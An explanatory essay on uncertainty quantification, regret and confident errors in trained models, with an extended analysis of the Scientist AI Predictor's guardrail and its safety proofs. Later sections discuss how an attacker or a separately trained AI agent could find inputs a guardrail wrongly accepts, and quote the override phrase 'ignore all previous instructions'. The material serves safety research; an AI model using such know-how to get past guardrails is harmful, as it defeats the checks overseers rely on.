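# How well a trained model stands in for the best possible predictor, and when uncertainty estimates reveal its confident errors

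## The ideal predictor, the trained model and three kinds of confident error

A predictive model takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. During training, a program adjusts internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a finite collection of examples with known outcomes. The trained model only approximates the best forecast anyone could make from the input. It may fall short because the examples are few, because its mathematical form doesn't suit the problem, or because users supply inputs unlike anything in the training data. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to give each prediction a number showing how far to trust it.

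Such a number matters most for errors that look like correct predictions. The widely used survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Whether this confidence was a fault depends on what probabilities a better predictor would have assigned, and the literature uses two ideal predictors for the comparison.

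### Two ideal predictors

For each input x, the Bayes-optimal predictor returns the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution of outcomes, p*(y | x). The loss is a rule that scores how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. This definition doesn't involve learning. The Bayes-optimal predictor still makes mistakes, because the same input can lead to different outcomes.

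The posterior predictor has only a prior and the training data. The prior assigns a weight to each hypothesis θ about how inputs lead to outcomes. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the training data D, and rescales the products to sum to one. The new weights p(θ | D) form the posterior, and the prediction is the average over all hypotheses in proportion to them:

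p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) compares the two predictors, and a coin example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 35% of the time, but ten tosses happen to give six heads. (Six or more heads turn up in just under 10% of such runs.) The Bayes-optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.35 on the next toss and predicts tails. It ignores the ten tosses because it already has the coin's true probability.

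The posterior predictor needs a prior for the unknown bias. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses Beta(2, 2) for a coin like this. This prior favours biases near one half and has the same effect as having already seen two heads and two tails. After k heads in N tosses, the predicted probability of heads is (2 + k)/(4 + N), here 8/14 or 0.57, so the posterior predictor calls heads. The calculation is correct, but the sample was unlucky. After 1,000 tosses with 350 heads, the same formula gives 0.351, and the two ideal predictors practically agree. The convergence is slow because the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this limit as typical of machine learning.

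A realistic problem is like a huge collection of coins, one for each possible input, most of which nobody has tossed. The hypotheses let us use results from the tossed coins to predict the rest, so the prior matters far more than it does for a single coin.

A trained neural network is neither of these predictors. Computing the exact posterior over its millions of parameters is infeasible, and ordinary training produces a single set of parameter values. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an AI system that would only predict and never pursue goals, therefore uses separate symbols for the trained predictor (Q), the posterior it approximates (P_n), and the unknown true distribution (P*).

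### Regret and its causes

Regret is the trained model's expected loss on an input minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a model had learned exactly the posterior predictor's answer for the coin above. If the loss counts wrong calls, the model errs on 65% of tosses and the Bayes-optimal predictor on 35%, so the regret is 0.30. If four of the ten tosses had been heads instead of six, the model would have given heads a probability of 0.43 and called tails. Its regret under that loss would then be zero, although its probability would still be 8 percentage points too high. A loss that scores the probability itself would penalize that error.

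*DEUP* (2021), a method for predicting a model's errors, already used this excess over the Bayes-optimal predictor to measure missing knowledge. Four things can produce the excess, and Haußmann and colleagues define a separate distance measure for each.

The error in the coin example comes from too little data. A different sample of the same size would have led to a different model, and more data fixes the problem. A second cause is a model family that excludes the truth. If the true relation is curved and the family contains only straight lines, even the best line will be wrong no matter how much data there is. A third cause is imperfect training. Two runs on identical data can produce different models because they started from different random parameters, saw the examples in a different order or stopped at a different time. Finally, people may use the model outside its training conditions,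 where the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed or where no training example constrained the model's answer.

Researchers disagree about how much the model family matters for neural networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that these networks can represent almost any function, so the gap between the truth and the best member of the family practically disappears. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, reply that training may not lead to the truth even if the family contains it. With finite data, regularisation, a set of penalties and restraints that keep a network from fitting noise, shifts the average trained network away from the truth in a consistent direction. Jiménez and colleagues call this effect estimation bias. Averaging over any number of training runs would not remove it, which makes it hard to detect from the model alone.

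The four causes also interact. For example, more data can make training more or less stable. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) measures only the sum of the four. Measuring even the sum requires the true distribution, which an ordinary dataset with one label per input does not supply. The paper instead uses a dataset in which many people labelled the same input. CIFAR-10H, for instance, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and the spread of those labels stands in for the true distribution.

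### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The expected loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or computation could remove it. The distinction began in risk analysis and reliability engineering, and machine learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure about this as about a coin toss, but can remove only the uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

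A posterior predictor can give the same probability whether its hypotheses agree or disagree. Suppose one coin is certainly fair and another has a bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The predictor gives heads a probability of one half for both, so telling them apart requires looking at the individual hypotheses it averages. The usual tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for certainty. Both averaged predictions have an entropy of 1 bit. The fair coin has only one possible hypothesis, which also has an entropy of 1 bit. The unknown coin's hypotheses include very lopsided coins, and their entropies average 0.72 bits. Subtracting the hypotheses' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the mutual information score, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.28 bits for the unknown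 one. The score rises when plausible hypotheses disagree, and for a posterior predictor it equals the expected regret under logarithmic loss. Many authors use the variance of the hypotheses' predictions for the same purpose.

Which uncertainty is irreducible depends on the available inputs. Two classes may overlap when a model has only one measurement but separate cleanly when it has a second. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but the richer model needs more data to fit and so starts with more epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, a die roll is unpredictable only for a model that does not track the die's motion. Haußmann and colleagues add that this argument does not extend to quantum events such as radioactive decay, which in standard theory no extra measurement would make predictable. For a given model and set of inputs, however, the division between aleatoric and epistemic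 uncertainty is definite, and so is the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### Where uncertainty scores come from

The score that takes the least computation is the model's own top probability, with a low value indicating doubt. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains that this score can mislead because a classifier has to divide a total probability of one among the classes it has. A model that reads handwritten digits, for example, must label a squashed insect as a digit. Developers cannot easily add a "none of the above" class, because they have no data representing everything that might fall into it. The top probability also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as the example of the two coins shows.

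An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement is the epistemic score. The models should agree where the training data constrained them and disagree where it did not. But ordinary ensembles can understate uncertainty when the models learn similar functions, so some researchers add a term to the training objective that pushes the models to differ.

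MC dropout imitates an ensemble but requires training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. MC dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. The spread of the resulting predictions is the uncertainty score.

Bayesian neural networks place a prior on the parameters, approximate the resulting posterior, and measure how much the predictions vary across it. How well this works depends heavily on the quality of the approximation. Haußmann and colleagues trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points after removing every training point from a central square. A slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior distinguished the region where the classes overlap from regions without data. A faster method, which fits one bell-shaped distribution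 to the posterior, attributed most of the uncertainty in the empty square to noise (aleatoric uncertainty), although it came from a lack of data.

Evidential networks produce their uncertainty score in a single pass. They output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. In the usual version, the network assigns each class an amount of "evidence", and the score is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. The score is 1 with no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) reviews serious objections to these networks. The learned score does not always behave like the spread of a posterior, and it may not fall to zero even with unlimited data.

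The last family of scores measures distance in feature space. Before a network classifies an input, it converts the input into a list of internal numbers, called features. The score measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training examples, or how sparse the training features are around them. It indicates how familiar the input is, not whether the prediction is right. Hoarau notes that the score has no natural scale, although it can still rank inputs sensibly.

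All of these methods rely on assumptions where there is no training data. Haußmann and colleagues tested four techniques, including a Bayesian network and an ensemble, on a one-dimensional curve. Within the training interval, the error bars contained the true value about as often as they were supposed to. On a test range that extended beyond the interval, none of the four techniques maintained its intended rate.

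### How researchers grade a score

Selective prediction lets the model abstain on the inputs where its uncertainty score is highest. The share of inputs it still answers is the coverage, and its average loss on those is the selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage shows how good the score is, because a good score makes risk drop quickly as coverage falls. The ideal score for this purpose is the model's total expected loss on the input, including the loss due to noise. Franc and Paplham propose abstaining on high regret instead, so that the model abstains only where better knowledge would help.

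Their example shows how the two policies differ. The outcome follows a straight line plus noise that grows with x, and the model learns the line from ten points scattered around x = 0. At x = 0, in the middle of the training data, the noise alone has a variance of 2.66, so a model that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 abstains there. But the ten points determine the line's height at x = 0 fairly well, so a model that abstains when regret exceeds 1 gives an answer. It abstains only far from the data, where a small error in the slope causes a large error in the prediction.

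Another common test mixes normal inputs with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, and checks whether the score separates them. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case, here an OOD input, above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. FPR@95 uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Paplhám and colleagues describe the reverse convention, in which the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. FPR@95 results are not comparable across the two conventions.

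The two metrics can leave different impressions of the same detector. Suppose that 80% of OOD inputs score above every normal input and the other 20% have the same score distribution as normal inputs. The AUROC is 0.90, which sounds strong, but the FPR@95 is 0.19, meaning the detector accepts almost one OOD input in five. Neither metric takes the model's answers into account, so a detector can do well on both while the model's worst mistakes fall on inputs that look normal.

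### Three kinds of confident error

Suppose a model is given a patient's retinal scan and assigns "healthy" a probability of 98%, but the patient has the disease. This error has three quite different possible explanations.

The error may have been bad luck. Perhaps 2% of patients with scans indistinguishable from this one do have the disease. The Bayes-optimal predictor would then also have assigned a 98% probability to no disease, so the model's regret is zero, and an epistemic score that flagged this scan would wrongly indicate ignorance. Only new information, such as a blood test, could have improved the prediction, and adding it would change the prediction problem.

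The error may have been a deviation, meaning that the model was confident and the posterior predictor was not. Perhaps the training data held very few scans of this type. A careful reasoner with the same data would then have put "healthy" at 70%, while the network extended a pattern from other scans and stayed just as confident. Bengio and colleagues define this formally, with an adjustable margin. At one setting, a query belongs to the failure set if the trained predictor gives an answer a probability above 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%, or if the trained predictor gives it less than 5% and the posterior gives it more than 10%. Their definition covers all unwarranted confidence, even when the answer happens to be right.

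It may also have been a shared error, where the posterior predictor itself was confident and wrong because of its prior or its data. Perhaps the clinic that supplied the training scans had recorded early cases of the disease as healthy. Anyone who trusted those records would have answered 98%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior in their own design can be wrong because of a bad prior, insufficient data or a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth, and that their safety argument holds relative to the posterior and not to the world.

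Telling which kind of confident error occurred requires either repeated outcomes for the same input or an artificial problem whose true distribution the experimenter chose, because a single wrong prediction isn't enough to distinguish the kinds.

An epistemic score could in principle flag only the deviation. Such a score estimates regret from the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. In a deviation, some of those hypotheses contradict the model's answer, or all of them give it a lower probability than the model does, and a score could detect either. Mutual information detects only the contradiction, so detecting the lower probability requires comparing the model's probability directly with the posterior predictor's. In a shared error, hypotheses that support the wrong answer have nearly all the weight, so the expected regret is close to zero even though the actual regret is large.

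After a coin lands heads in 980 of 1,000 tosses, the posterior predictor described earlier gives heads a 98% probability on the next toss, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point around the estimated bias. If someone then swaps the coin for one that nearly always lands tails, both numbers stay the same because the predictor's hypotheses didn't include a swap.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a case where the hypotheses agree only because of which ones were considered. Points of two classes lie in a plane, and every straight boundary that fits them puts a new point in the positive class. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some fit the same data equally well but put the new point in the negative class. A reasoner who considered only straight lines would report no doubt, and would be wrong if the true boundary curved around the point. A distance score doesn't depend on the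 hypotheses about the boundary, so it might have revealed this error if the new point lay far from the others. It would not have revealed the retinal error, because the mislabelled examples there lie close to the input.

Even deviations may go undetected in practice, because nobody has the exact posterior of a large network. Real scores come from the trained model or related models, which may deviate in the same way, and an attacker who knows which score is used can look for inputs that keep it low. Rudner and Toner warn that all members of an ensemble may give the same incorrect answer and so create a false impression of confidence. Jiménez and colleagues deliberately produced such a case with a target curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept an ensemble from learning the oscillations. Its members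 missed them in much the same way, so the epistemic score stayed low where the prediction was systematically wrong, and the ensemble's error was misclassified as noise in the data.

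## Why a small average gap does not guarantee any single prediction

Developers usually judge a model by its average loss over many test inputs. That average can be very close to the lowest achievable value even when the model is badly wrong on some inputs. A short calculation shows how many such inputs a given average allows.

### From an average to individual inputs

Log loss, the standard loss for training classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.01 nats if the model gave that outcome a probability of 99%, 0.69 nats at 50%, and 10 nats at one chance in 22,000.

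For an input x, let p*(y | x) be the true probability of outcome y and q(y | x) the model's. Under log loss the Bayes-optimal predictor simply reports p*. The model's regret is therefore

−Σ p*(y | x) log q(y | x) + Σ p*(y | x) log p*(y | x) = Σ p*(y | x) log [p*(y | x) / q(y | x)]

where the sums run over all possible outcomes. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is zero when the two agree, positive otherwise, and has no upper limit. Consider again the coin that lands heads 35% of the time, and a model that gives heads 57%. The model loses 0.75 nats per toss on average and the Bayes-optimal predictor 0.65, so the KL divergence is 0.10. Averaging over inputs gives the general result: a model's excess log loss equals its average KL divergence from the ideal prediction.

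Markov's inequality uses this average to limit how common large gaps can be. Suppose a fraction f of inputs have a gap of at least a nats. Those inputs alone contribute at least f × a to the average, and the other inputs can't offset this because no gap is negative. So f is at most the average divided by a. If the average gap is 0.01 nats, at most 0.01/10 of inputs, or one in a thousand, can have a gap of 10 nats or more. A model reaches that limit if it has no gap on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and a 10-nat gap on the other one.

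Smaller gaps can be far more common. The table gives the maximum frequency of each error, taken alone, when the average excess is 0.01 nats.

| Model's probability for its answer | Ideal probability | Gap in nats | Largest possible share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.995% | 0% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 98% | 2% | 3.7 | 0.27% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.021 | 48% |

These are worst cases. Another model with the same average gap might be off by 0.01 nats on every input and never be seriously wrong, and the average doesn't distinguish the two models. Ordinary testing may miss the difference too. If one input in a thousand triggers the 10-nat error, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input. Testers also rarely know the excess loss, because a total loss of 0.66 nats could include 0.65 nats of noise or only 0.50.

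The average also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose the model is used where the one-in-a-thousand inputs are a hundred times as common. They now make up a tenth of all inputs, and the average excess is at least 0.1 × 10 = 1 nat, a hundred times the tested value, although the model hasn't changed. In general, if no input becomes more than c times as common, the average rises by at most a factor of c. No such c exists when someone can send the same bad input every time, or an input that the test distribution never produced.

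### Epistemic caution in the Scientist AI Predictor

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to show that confident deviations become rare in a system designed to avoid them. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing an AI system called Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

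The design differs from a language model's in its data and training target. A preprocessing step marks most text as a record of what someone said, and reserves a separate syntax for measurements, program outputs and proven results. The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they said, and estimates, as one of the unknowns, whether their claims are true. Training minimizes a weighted average of losses over training queries, which is zero only when Q equals the posterior P_n on every query.

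The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the Predictor confidently underestimated the chance of harm, the system could release such an answer.

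For any margin ρ between 0 and 1, Bengio and colleagues define the failure set as all queries for which

Either Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and P_n(y | x) > ρ.

Setting ρ to 0.1 gives the thresholds mentioned earlier. The second condition matters most for a guardrail because it covers harms that the Predictor confidently underrates. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries in the failure set goes to zero as training continues. Deployment queries are drawn from a distribution λ, which describes what the system will be asked in use.

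The proof needs one assumption, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on deployment queries. This means there is a tolerance δ_t that shrinks to zero as training time t increases, and the share of deployment queries on which Q and P_n differ by more than δ_t also shrinks to zero.

On any query in the failure set, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2, which is five percentage points when ρ is 0.1. After enough training, δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, so Q and P_n differ by more than δ_t on every query in the failure set. By assumption, the share of queries where they differ by more than δ_t goes to zero, so the share in the failure set does too.

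### What the convergence assumption contains

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that all sizeable gaps become rare, since confident deviations are one kind of sizeable gap. The proof doesn't use the special treatment of human text, the search for explanations or the disinterested training. These can only serve as reasons to believe the assumption.

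Part of the assumption would follow from successful training. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact loss open, but suppose it were the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality implies that two probabilities for a yes-or-no statement that differ by δ have a KL divergence of at least 2δ². Markov's inequality then limits the share of *training* queries with a gap above δ to the average loss divided by 2δ². With an average loss of 0.0001 nats, at most 2% of training queries could have a gap above five percentage points, and with a loss of zero, none could.

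We must still assume that training approaches zero loss and that success on training queries carries over to deployment queries. Even if the best solution is unique, a finite network may be unable to represent it, or gradient descent may not find it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior and the fixed dataset determine the posterior's answer to every possible query, including queries about the future. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, training the network to match the posterior therefore takes more computation, not new labelled examples. But there are far too many possible queries to train on them all, so the network has to generalize from those it trained on. Bengio and colleagues describe a network's quick, single-pass answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution". A second component, the Explainer, is meant to help by proposing intermediate statements. The Predictor then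 estimates the probabilities of these statements and averages over them.

The design also requires that safety-relevant queries receive at least a fixed share of the training weight. This helps, but the average excess on those queries can still be much larger than the overall average. If they receive 1% of the weight and the overall average excess is 0.01 nats, their average could be as high as 1 nat. The requirement also sets no minimum weight for any particular query in the group.

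Guardrail queries are especially hard because they concern what would happen *if* the system released a given answer. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such counterfactuals an open problem. They describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues say that epistemic caution still needs to be validated empirically. This is difficult because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a system of this scope and compare the Predictor with it.

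The result is also purely asymptotic and gives no convergence rate, so a developer who stops training at some point can't use it to determine how large the failure set still is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare this to the way well-established scientific theories fail when experiments reach untested conditions. Even a very small share of such queries can matter at scale. If one query in a million is in the failure set, a system that answers ten million queries a day makes about ten such errors daily.

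Published criticism has instead questioned whether the posterior is a good target. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that no amount of passively collected data can identify the correct causal model. Two things may occur together because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how someone selected the data. Without experiments or prior assumptions about causes, the data can't show which explanation is correct. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

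This objection doesn't affect the proof, which concerns only the distance between Q and P_n. How serious it is depends on the prior. If several causal models fit the data equally well and the prior weights them evenly, the posterior keeps weight on all of them and gives an intermediate probability, which is less useful but not overconfident. If the prior strongly favours a wrong model, the result is a shared error, which the failure set excludes by definition.

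### Queries chosen to find the errors

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument because their convergence assumption keeps the query distribution λ fixed as the Predictor improves, while an attacker's queries depend on the Predictor. The assumption may hold as the share of queries on which the Predictor fails shrinks from one in a thousand to one in a billion, but an attacker who can find the remaining failures still succeeds every time. One could instead define λ to include the attacker's queries, but assuming convergence would then amount to assuming that attacks fail.

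The design may still block some attacks. The data format marks outside text as something a person wrote, so the Predictor receives "ignore all previous instructions" as a fact about what someone wrote, which it isn't trained to obey. This defence works against text that poses as a command, but less well against a description of a harmful action whose probability of harm the network underestimates.

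The attacker can also be an AI agent. In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that an agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because every guardrail, like any neural network, will make some mistakes. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keeping the agent from optimizing heavily where the guardrail is uncertain. This restricts the agent's search, but only if the system can tell where the guardrail is uncertain.

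Bengio and colleagues address the remaining errors with a separate safety theorem about harms that require many coordinated mistakes. The theorem groups possible Predictors by their training loss. The probability that training yields a dangerous one is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group at random initialization and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To illustrate why R might be tiny, they describe a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of misjudging every turn would be 10^−20,000.

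The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration. Independence would be a poor assumption for a trained network, because a single blind spot for one type of manipulation could cause the same misjudgement in thousands of conversations. R also counts such cases, but its size is then an open question. Bengio and colleagues give a structural argument that it is small, but say this has not yet been formally established for specific scenarios. The theorem does not cover harms that need only one wrong answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

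### Margins and abstention

For errors due to limited computation, Bengio and colleagues propose using conservative margins and abstaining where uncertainty is large. Suppose the system may release an answer only if the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the system can safely release answers that the Predictor estimates to have a probability of harm below 0.6%. If the error could be a full percentage point, no estimate is low enough and the system must withhold every answer. Margins are therefore practical only when the error is small compared with the threshold. This is hard to achieve for severe harms, because people would tolerate them only at very low probabilities.

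The error bound holds only with probability 1 − β over queries. If β is 0.1%, the margin may fail on one query in a thousand, and any confident deviation larger than the margin is one of these failures. Raising the margin for all queries would reduce β, but the system would abstain more often. The system needs an error estimate specific to each query to catch the rare bad one without rejecting most good ones.

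An earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), builds caution into the target instead. Averaging over the posterior can make an action look safe even when the correct theory predicts harm. The paper therefore bounds the risk using the most pessimistic theory, with a correction for how plausible each theory is. If a theory with 5% of the posterior weight predicts certain harm and all others predict none, the average risk is 5%, but a bound that counts this theory as plausible treats the action as dangerous. This helps when the correct theory has little weight in the average. Approximation error remains, because a real system would still need a network to find the pessimistic theory and estimate its weight.

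Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the Predictor's error to future work, and suggest training an error estimator to adjust the guardrail's threshold. Their framework already allows a related check. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim with a definite answer, so the Predictor can be queried for the probability that it is true. A probability near one half would show that the Predictor can't determine whether the posterior it is meant to approximate is below 1%. But the same network produces both estimates, so if it has learned to ignore a hazard, it may also assign a high probability to this statement when it is false.

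Bengio said in the interview that he has a recipe for training an uncertainty estimate, and that the formal guarantees don't need it. This is true of the theorem about coordinated harms. But a margin against a single confident deviation does need the estimate, which must be large on queries where the Predictor's output shows no uncertainty.

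## When an uncertainty score equals the gap, and when it cannot

If a learner computes its posterior exactly, its mutual information score for each query equals its expected regret under log loss, so the score is an estimate of its error. The derivation of this identity also shows how the score can be zero for a network that is badly wrong.

### The mutual information identity

For a given input, let p_θ(y) be the probability that hypothesis θ assigns to outcome y. Let q(y) be the learner's prediction, which averages p_θ(y) over the posterior. If θ is the truth, the learner's regret is the KL divergence between p_θ and q. The learner doesn't know θ, but it can average this regret over the posterior. With E for that average and H for entropy,

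E[Σ p_θ(y) log (p_θ(y) / q(y))] = −E[H(p_θ)] − Σ E[p_θ(y)] log q(y) = H(q) − E[H(p_θ)]

The last step holds because E[p_θ(y)] is the prediction q(y), and the result is the mutual information score. Under squared loss, the score is instead the variance of the hypotheses' predictions. Paplhám and colleagues describe both correspondences as exact for a Bayesian model.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one gives rain a probability of 0.95 while the other gives it 0.05. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.6931 nats. Each hypothesis alone has an entropy of 0.1985 nats, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.495 nats. Computed directly, the regret is 0.95 log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.5), also 0.495 nats.

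In this example the regret is the same whichever hypothesis is true. Usually the regret depends on which one is true, and the score gives only its expected value. If the hypothesis that favours rain has 90% of the weight, the predicted chance of rain is 0.86 and the score is 0.21 nats. The actual regret is 0.04 nats if that hypothesis is true and 1.68 nats if the other one is.

If both members of a two-member ensemble give rain a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.10, their average is also 0.95. The two entropies cancel, so the score is zero, but the regret is 0.10 log(0.10/0.95) + 0.90 log(0.90/0.05), or 2.38 nats. The score misses this regret because it averages regret over the members' own predictions, and neither prediction is close to the true probability. Experiments with a known ideal predictor have measured this failure to detect shared bias.

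The identity also requires the learner's prediction to be q. If a network predicts r instead, its expected regret is the mutual information plus the KL divergence between q and r. For the retinal scan that the network rated 98% instead of 70%, this extra term is 0.58 nats, which disagreement among the hypotheses doesn't measure.

### What the identity assumes

The algebra holds for any posterior, but the score matches the actual regret only if the prior is suitable. If many coins have biases that follow the Beta(2, 2) prior used earlier, then after ten tosses of each, the average score across the coins equals the average regret. If every coin instead lands heads 99% of the time, ten tosses will usually give ten heads, and the learner will then predict heads with a probability of 0.86. Its score is then 0.033 nats, but its regret is 0.116 nats.

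With more data the prior matters less, provided the model family contains the true distribution. Jain and Bates (2025) show in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that, for a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p, the score then approaches the variance of the model's estimate of p divided by 2p(1 − p). It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. The same standard error gives a higher score when the outcome is nearly certain. For example, a standard error of two percentage points gives a score of 0.0008 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.0042 nats when p is 0.95.

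Jain and Bates use this result to connect the Bayesian score with ensembles. They show that a bootstrap, which retrains the model many times on randomly reweighted copies of the data, gives the same score in large samples. They split the bootstrap score into a part due to reweighting and a part due to the random seeds that control initialization and data order. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seeds. In their experiments, the seeds accounted for most of the score, which may explain why ordinary ensembles work as well as they do.

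This evidence is encouraging but limited. The proof assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data can identify the parameters. Neural networks violate the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function. The target also leaves out any bias in the model family, so an ensemble can match the target closely and still miss that bias.

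### Abstaining when expected regret is high

Franc and Paplham derive a decision rule from expected regret. Suppose that abstaining carries a fixed penalty δ, and that the penalty for answering is the regret of the answer. The best policy is to give the posterior predictor's answer when its expected regret is at most δ, and otherwise to abstain. The proof treats each input separately. Of all possible answers, the posterior predictor's has the lowest expected loss, and therefore the lowest expected regret. The best option is then whichever is smaller, that regret or δ.

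The right score depends on the loss. If the loss only counts wrong answers, the expected regret is the average of the hypotheses' top probabilities minus the top probability of the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses put the probability of rain at 0.95 and 0.60. The mutual information is 0.10 nats, but rain is the more likely outcome under both, so knowing which one is true wouldn't change the answer and this expected regret is zero. A system that only has to say "rain" or "no rain" should therefore answer, though one that has to report a probability might reasonably abstain.

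Franc and Paplham tested the rule on cubic curves with coefficients drawn from a known prior, which allowed exact inference. Across 3,000 trials for each training set size, abstaining when expected regret was high gave the lowest average regret on the accepted inputs. Abstaining on total uncertainty did almost as well with little training data, because lack of knowledge then made up most of the total. With more data, noise made up most of the total, and abstaining on it did no better than abstaining on noise alone. The experiment satisfies every condition of the identity, so it confirms the rule but does not show how well approximate scores would follow it.

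A developer may want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on accepted inputs. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for this purpose is (1 − λ)A + λE, where A is the loss due to noise, E is the regret, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. When λ is 1/2, the score ranks inputs by total expected loss, and when λ is 1, it ranks them by regret alone. A and E are the true values, which a deployed system has to estimate.

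### Why one predictive distribution is not enough

An ordinary classifier returns a single set of probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that this output represents only aleatoric uncertainty because it treats the relation between inputs and outcomes as known. More training data of the usual kind does not remove this limitation.

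*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The scans to which the model gives a probability of 50% might all be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each. Or half might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell the two groups apart. The model's regret is zero on each ambiguous scan and 0.69 nats on each clear one.

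If every scan appears once with one label, both situations produce the same data, a long list of scans with half of them labeled "cast". The model is also calibrated in both, meaning that outcomes it gives a 50% probability occur half the time. Calibration compares predictions with averages over groups of inputs, so it doesn't reveal how much the true probability varies within a group.

If we assume that similar scans have similar true probabilities, a model can treat neighbouring scans as repeated observations of nearly the same thing. Every method that estimates epistemic uncertainty from one label per input relies on some assumption like this, and its estimate is wrong when the assumption is wrong.

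### Training a network to output its own uncertainty

Developers of evidential networks hope to estimate epistemic uncertainty directly from single labels. They train the network to minimize a loss that compares its distribution over probabilities, Q, with the observed label. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that the usual losses don't reward a Q that accurately represents the learner's epistemic uncertainty.

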